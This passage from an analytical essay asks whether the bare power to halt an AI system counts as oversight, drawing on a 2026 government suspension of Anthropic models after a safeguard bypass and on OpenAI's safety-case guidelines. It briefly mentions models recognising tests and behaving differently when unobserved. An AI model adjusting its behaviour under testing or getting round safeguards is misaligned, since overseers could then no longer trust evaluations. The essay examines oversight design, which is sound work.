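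The order arrived at 5.21 p.m. It was an "is-informed" letter, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as a directive requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access. This covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A narrower stop would have satisfied the order, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone by about 10 p.m.

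Fable had been public for only three days, so few people can have come to depend on it. Even so, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration among security and technology companies, some of which wanted to use the models to find flaws before attackers did. OpenAI made a similar complaint when the government restricted the release of its GPT-5.6 model later that month. In a statement that appears in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it argued that case-by-case government access keeps the best tools from defenders.

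Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the bypass technique was narrow, revealed only minor and already known flaws, and gave users nothing they could not get from other public models. It argued that if such a bypass justified a recall, the whole industry would have to stop releasing new models. This objection concerns false alarms, because if every model has some narrow bypass, finding one does not help distinguish dangerous models from safe ones.

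The government argued that Fable was more dangerous than other models, so a weakness in its safeguards mattered more. An official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. This argument is a reasonable ground for a temporary stop when a credible tester reports a bypass and officials don't yet know how far it extends. The argument weakened as evidence came in. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, said the researchers had only asked the kind of question that defenders normally ask. Anthropic later tested the technique on other models. Many less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

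The restart took much longer than the stop. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, but many experts thought no such safeguards existed. Under that condition, the models would have stayed offline indefinitely. The parties instead settled on a new classifier that Anthropic trained to block the reported technique. On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal.

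Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and that what still gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. If the classifier missed one attempt in a hundred, independently each time, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. The safety of the restart therefore depends heavily on whether the remaining answers are harmless, which takes cybersecurity expertise to assess. The 99 per cent figure also covers only one technique. A lasting drawback of the fix is that the classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

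It is unclear whether the government approved the restart because the fault had been fixed or because it had never been serious. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. In his notice withdrawing the controls, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to the risks "now presented" by the models, which suggests something had improved. But Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were that strong, the original alarm seems much less justified.

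Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that the order was based on a risk evaluation, not a phone call. He added that such letters do not need review by other departments, as licences do, and that assessing models was the testing centre's job (S&P Global, 2026). The government has not published the evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell what would justify the next stop or what would end it.

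Anthropic acknowledges that developers and governments have no agreed standard for judging how serious a bypass is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has proposed scoring each bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. People with less expertise could use these scores, but specialists would have to produce them.

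### Leaving the restart to experts

A stop may have to happen within minutes, but a restart can usually wait. An overseer who cannot judge a system could stop it on a crude signal and let specialists decide when to restart it. The blogger thezvi takes a similar view of governments in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. He thinks the White House had no good evidence against Fable, but that it needs the power to take such a model offline. He also thinks it deserves some deference when it declares an emergency, and that someone must then examine the facts.

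This is a good answer where the specialists exist. Surgeons can find out whether a diagnostic tool has been missing torn ligaments, and the overseer who suspended it doesn't need their skills. But the power to stop still depends on somebody being able to judge the system. If nobody can, an overseer who stops it must either leave it off for good or restart it on a guess.

More time helps only with questions that investigation can settle. The dispute over Fable was fairly tractable because Anthropic could give the same task to weaker models and compare the results. If a model had an ability that no other model shared, this comparison would show only that the ability was new. Specialists would then have to decide how dangerous it was and whether the safeguards contained it, and they might be no more able to judge this than the person who stopped the system.

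The people who know a system best tend to work for the company that wants it back in use. Boeing had to convince a regulator that had its own engineers and an established certification process, but Perez found no AI law that determines who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence. He proposes that emergency orders set conditions for resuming and name who may certify that the system meets them. He also proposes that each order expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that it is necessary, which would protect companies from stops that continue without a reason. But an authority that could not tell whether the fault remained might be unable to show that the order was still necessary, and the system could then return to use without anyone having judged it safe.

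## Is the power to halt a form of oversight on its own?

Suppose a hospital makes its night manager the overseer of the tool that reads knee scans. She can switch the tool off at any time, but she cannot read a scan herself. Her only authority is to halt the tool, and scholars disagree about whether that is oversight.

Part of the disagreement is about what oversight is for. At a 2025 research seminar reported by Langer and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg listed several purposes, including lower risk, accountability and human autonomy. She noted that the AI Act has a narrower aim, to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An arrangement can serve one of these purposes well and another badly, so each of the five positions below has some merit.

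### The charge that it is hollow

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills and other documents that call for human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require, and that officials adopt doubtful algorithms because the policies lead them to expect it. If both claims are true, the policies protect the algorithms more than they protect the public.

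To support the first premise, Green cites a study in which London police judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often override risk-assessment tools, but they typically make worse decisions when they do, for example by detaining defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. However, staff who used a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

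The second premise rests on statements by courts and officials. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in sentencing, reasoning that judges remain free to decide how to use them. Allegheny County claimed that its tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because its workers were willing to use their discretion.

This evidence applies poorly to the night manager, who never overrides anything. Green defines human oversight as human judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a specific prediction, so the studies are about overriding predictions. When the possible harm is grave, stopping a system requires much weaker evidence than overriding its output, so someone who would be hopeless at correcting diagnoses might still respond sensibly to an alarm.

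However, this objection does not refute the second premise. If the hospital's board buys a doubtful tool because somebody can always switch it off, it makes the mistake Green describes, even if the manager responds well to alarms. The board would need to know how many harmful runs she is likely to stop, and it probably has no idea.

A related charge is that the overseer takes the blame for failures she could not have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the person shields the technology and its makers from blame as a car's crumple zone shields the driver from the force of a crash. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, count absorbing liability among the roles that people play in automated systems, whether or not anyone intended it. *AI Agents Under EU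 Law* (2026) reports that Melanie Fink, who wrote a commentary on Article 14, similarly warns that the overseer may become a "liability sponge".

After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. She had been looking away from the road and could have braked, so the blame was at least partly deserved. The night manager would have a better defence, because she could not have told that a reading was wrong however closely she paid attention. She would not be to blame under Sterz and colleagues' account of moral responsibility, but a hospital looking for someone to discipline may consider less carefully what she could have known.

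### A fail-safe with a narrow job

A more favourable view starts from Article 14(2), which treats oversight partly as a safeguard against risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements. If a fault appears while the system is running, somebody has to be able to stop the system, and that ability is worth having even if it prevents only part of the harm. Crootof and colleagues also recognise this role, distinguishing people who correct a system's errors from people who make it resilient, for instance by shutting it down in an emergency.

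Fink's reading of the article supports this limited role. In a podcast described by Universiteit Leiden (2026), she discussed how poorly people check the accuracy of algorithmic output. In her view, they can still hear the people affected, but they should not be the only safeguard against a disastrous decision.

The main danger in this position, which Fink also identifies, is that a hospital with a fail-safe may cut back on its other checks. In the earlier example, 1 per cent of runs cause harm, with a loss of 50 each time, so the average harm is 0.5 per run. An overseer who stops 60 per cent of harmful runs reduces it to 0.2. If the hospital is falsely reassured and relaxes its other checks, the average harm returns to 0.5 once the share of harmful runs reaches 2.5 per cent. If the overseer stops only 20 per cent of harmful runs, a rise to 1.25 per cent is enough, so a smaller lapse in the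 other checks cancels the benefit of a weaker overseer.

Defenders of the fail-safe can reply that the Act does not permit this trade, because a provider must meet the requirements on risk management, data and accuracy whether or not someone can stop the system. That is a good answer in principle, but in practice it depends on inspectors being able to tell when testing has become lax, and the presence of an overseer gives them one more reason not to check.

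The fail-safe also has to act before the harm is done. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that reviewing an agent's actions afterwards cannot be enough when its mistakes are irreversible and the remaining risk is unacceptable, as when it sends emails or makes payments. The paper proposes holding such actions for a person's approval while the agent continues with any work that does not depend on them. This makes a halt less disruptive and therefore easier to justify on weak evidence. But the person who releases a held payment has to judge it, which is harder than stopping the agent.

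### Refusing to let the system run

The night manager could also use her power before anything goes wrong, by keeping the tool off until its provider shows that it is safe. The provider knows more about the tool than she does, or can find out, and wants it in use, so her refusal gives the provider a reason to produce evidence that she could not collect herself.

OpenAI has adopted a version of this for its own models. Its September 2026 guidelines call for a safety case before a training run starts or continues. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, extends the approach to a model's whole life, with one review before the model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

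The reporter 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* how the September guidelines divide the work of judging a case. The training team has to explain how training avoids producing misaligned behaviour, how the sandbox contains the model, and how monitoring would catch misbehaviour. Another staff member then writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and estimating the risk independently, and the training team has to respond. Finally, the case goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security hole, later undermines the case, a prepared plan for pausing all affected training takes effect.

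The dissent report is particularly useful to a reader with little expertise. Someone who could not find the weakness in a safety case may still notice that the training team has not answered an objection to it.

Giving reviewers separate vetoes makes the company more cautious without making anyone better at judging. Suppose each of three reviewers independently rejects half of all bad cases and 10 per cent of good ones. Together they block 87.5 per cent of the bad cases, but they also block 27 per cent of the good ones. A single reviewer is five times as likely to reject a bad case as a good one, while the group is only about three times as likely. If the reviewers share the same blind spot, the second and third vetoes add little caution.

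All of this assumes that someone can judge the provider's case. If the overseer cannot tell a sound argument from an unsound one, the provider needs only to be persuasive. The reply is that judging an argument is usually easier than finding the fault oneself, and that the overseer can hire someone to judge it. OpenAI's guidelines would give auditors enough access to verify the claims in a case. An auditor can test whether a sandbox blocks a connection, but it is much harder to establish how a model behaves when nobody is testing it. Under the same guidelines, developers are to track whether models recognise a test and adjust their behaviour. If nobody can establish how a model behaves untested, a demand for proof leads either to a permanent refusal or to a decision on other grounds.

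OpenAI's reviewers also work for the company that wants the model, so their refusal is weaker than an outsider's. The guidelines are meant to correct for this by opening cases to internal oversight bodies and holding senior leaders accountable in their performance reviews for the safety of their runs. The night manager, by contrast, is independent of the provider, but her hospital is one of hundreds of customers and can hardly make the provider run new tests. A regulator could force the provider to run them by refusing on behalf of all its customers.

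### Oversight by the whole arrangement

The positions so far require one person to have both the knowledge and the power. Perez argues instead that a means of interruption is an institutional practice, of which the red button is only one part. An alarm can detect the problem, a radiologist can say what it means, and the night manager can switch off the tool. On this view, the hospital oversees the tool if these people and devices together reduce its risks, even though none could do so alone.

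The participants in the 2025 seminar described human oversight as something that can operate in several layers and through roles distributed across a team. Their framework includes the task the AI performs, the people who oversee it, the layers above them, and the technical and organisational support they need. *AI Agents Under EU Law* likewise expects agents to need some combination of continuous monitoring, intervention during an action, and later review.

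*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defends this view on legal grounds. It holds that an overseer can intervene without being a necessary part of every decision. A clerk who approves every output without looking at it takes part in every decision but oversees none of them. The paper contrasts Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which concerns whether a person took part in the decision, with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which concerns whether oversight is effective. The night manager can therefore count as an overseer without taking part in individual diagnoses, but being in the building is not enough.

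A chain of people and devices can fail at any link. If the alarm detects 90 per cent of harmful runs, someone reaches the radiologist in time in 80 per cent of those, and the manager then acts in 90 per cent of the remaining cases, the hospital stops only about 65 per cent of harmful runs, even though each link works at least 80 per cent of the time. A second, independent route with the same figures would raise the share to about 88 per cent, but two routes that rely on the same radiologist are not independent.

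Shared work can also leave nobody accountable. The developer can blame the hospital, the radiologist can say that no call came, and the manager can say that nobody told her to act. Widening "oversight" to cover everything makes this worse, and the seminar's working group on definitions resisted it. The group regarded training, design and working conditions as necessary for effective oversight, but not as oversight in themselves. That distinction is sensible, because even a well-designed screen provides no oversight if nobody watches it.

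The natural reply is to make a named person responsible for every link in the chain, including each handoff from one person to the next. Article 26(2) partly does this by requiring the deployer to assign oversight to particular people. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the Act places only minimal obligations on deployers to implement oversight measures, and that the abilities in Article 14(4) presuppose a control framework that is hard to establish for AI agents. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) raises the question of who should foresee an agent's problems, as opposed to reacting to them. It argues that if reaction alone is not effective enough, Article 14 also obliges providers to design for anticipation. But the deployer assigns the overseers, so the provider and the deployer could each leave anticipation to the other.

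### Taking people out of the stop path

If attention and hesitation are the weak points, engineers could remove the person. The argument is that a machine can compare a reading with a limit continuously and act within a fraction of a second, while a person gets bored, hesitates and worries about being wrong. Where a machine can detect the danger, waiting for a person only adds delay.

Driverless cars illustrate this. In the arrangement the seminar discussed, a remote overseer looks after a fleet and chooses routes or calls for help, while each car makes the time-critical decisions itself. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres a second, so if the overseer needed five seconds to understand what the camera showed, the car would have gone about 70 metres.

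OpenAI has also made some of its stops automatic, including the one that 日本時事新聞 reports for models that reach the internet. Under the September guidelines, a run also pauses if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, so a person has to act to keep the system running.

Automatic cut-offs respond only to what their designers foresaw, and they can break, as OpenAI's did in September, when someone had to stop the run by hand. Supporters of automation can rightly answer that this shows the need for a human backup, and that nobody should have had to wait for a person. But that answer concedes that automation is not enough on its own. The best design has a cut-off that needs nobody's permission and a person who can stop the system when the cut-off fails or something unforeseen happens.

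The AI Act points to the same design for high-risk systems. Article 14(4)(e) requires that natural persons be able to intervene in a system's operation or interrupt it, so a provider may add an automatic cut-off but may not use it to replace that human control.

### Three aims, three answers

The table sets each arrangement against the aims of lowering risk, keeping someone answerable and leaving people the final say.

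| Arrangement | Lower risk? | Someone answerable? | People have the final say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who can only stop | Not without a signal | Barely, since they lack the knowledge | Yes, as a veto |
| A fail-safe: the same person with a good alarm | Yes, for harms the alarm detects | For ignoring the alarm, but not for harms it misses | Yes |
| Refusal until the provider proves safety | Yes, if someone can judge the proof | Yes, those who write and approve the case | Yes, while people can do without the system |
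| Designers, alarms, experts and stoppers together | Yes, if every link works | Only if each link has a named person | Depends on who may order the stop |
| An automatic cut-off alone | Yes, for foreseen harms | Whoever chose the limit | Only if people can change the limit |

### Lower risk, and how to test for it

Inspectors could test empirically whether an overseer lowers risk. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* contrasts two ways of checking compliance with Article 14. In the first, an auditor works through a checklist with entries such as "There is a stop button that allows the human oversight person to intervene". The night manager's hospital would pass this entry even if nobody there knew when to press the button. In the second, overseers monitor a system for a set period, and researchers measure whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene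 when necessary and override correctly.

A test with planted faults could measure how often an overseer catches harmful runs, which is seldom possible in live use because harmful runs are rare. With 20 planted faults, an overseer who catches 60 per cent of harmful runs would catch 12 on average, and one who catches 20 per cent would catch 4. If the pass mark were 8, the better overseer would fail about 2 per cent of the time and the worse one would pass about 3 per cent of the time. The test would also need faultless runs, because otherwise an overseer who stopped every run would get a perfect score.

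The overseer would probably do better in the test than in ordinary work, because a manager who expects several faults in an afternoon pays more attention than one who has seen nothing go wrong for a month. Some of the planted faults should therefore arrive unannounced during ordinary shifts. The test would also cover only the kinds of fault the testers thought of.

Such studies are expensive, require expertise in psychology or user research, and may not carry over to other settings. The hospital might have to repeat them whenever the provider updates the tool or a new manager takes over. The paper therefore suggests combining the methods, for instance by adding an empirical test when a checklist does not give clear enough results. For stop buttons that condition seems wrong, because the button gives the clearest result on the checklist. It would be better to require the test wherever a missed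 stop could do serious harm, and to accept the checklist for minor systems.

According to the paper, almost any arrangement could count as compliant without such a standard. After an accident, the hospital could describe its night manager as the best oversight possible in the circumstances, and an auditor would have no standard to check that description against.

### Answerability and meaningful human control

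"Meaningful human control" began as a demand in the debate over autonomous weapons, where critics feared that nobody would be responsible for killings by machines. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) turned it into two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

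A person who only stops the system does not meet these conditions. The tool stops when the night manager commands it, but her command does not depend on whether patients are being harmed, so her power to stop it does not make it respond to their interests. If an alarm sounds when harm is likely, tracking improves, but only for the harms that trigger the alarm. Tracing fails because she does not understand what the tool can do.

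Someone other than the overseer may meet the requirement to understand the system, because the conditions do not require that person to watch it, or anyone to watch it at all. A pressure cut-off in a chemical plant can be under meaningful human control through the engineer who chose the limit and knows why, with no operator in the room. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account therefore supports the whole arrangement, including an automatic cut-off, more readily than it supports a lone person with a button.

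The tracing condition is harder to meet for more capable systems. It requires someone who understands the system's capabilities and likely effects, which is less demanding than judging each output. A developer could meet it for a diagnostic tool by knowing which injuries the tool detects, how often it errs and what happens to patients when it does. Perhaps nobody meets it for a model whose abilities surprise its own developers. Appointing an overseer does not help in that case because it provides someone to blame but nobody who understood the risk, which is Elish's complaint.

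A safety case serves this aim better than it lowers risk. Even if its argument turns out to be wrong, it gives an investigator a starting point, because it records who relied on which evidence, who objected and who allowed the run to continue.

### The final say

The night manager's power to halt looks strongest when the aim is to leave people the final say. A town council may reject facial recognition even after hearing that it is accurate, and a patient may refuse to let a machine read a scan. Neither has to show that the machine would have been wrong. They only have to know what they want, which takes no expertise in the system.

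In the earlier example, an overseer who stopped one run in ten at random lost an average of 0.049 per run. That loss is a reason to take the button away if the only aim is to lower risk, but people who also value being able to refuse can reasonably decide to accept it.

But the final say has to belong to the right people, and the manager may keep a tool running that most of the patients would reject. Green's remedy is to make the decision earlier and involve more people. A public agency would have to justify in writing why it wants an algorithm, with evidence that any human oversight it proposes works, and could adopt the algorithm only after democratic review and approval. Refusing is easy at that stage because nobody depends on the system yet. But the review comes too early to deal with a fault that appears in the third year, so the public would still need someone who can stop the system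 on its behalf.

How freely someone can use a veto also depends on the information they receive. If the provider decides which incidents the night manager hears about, it can largely decide when she halts the system.
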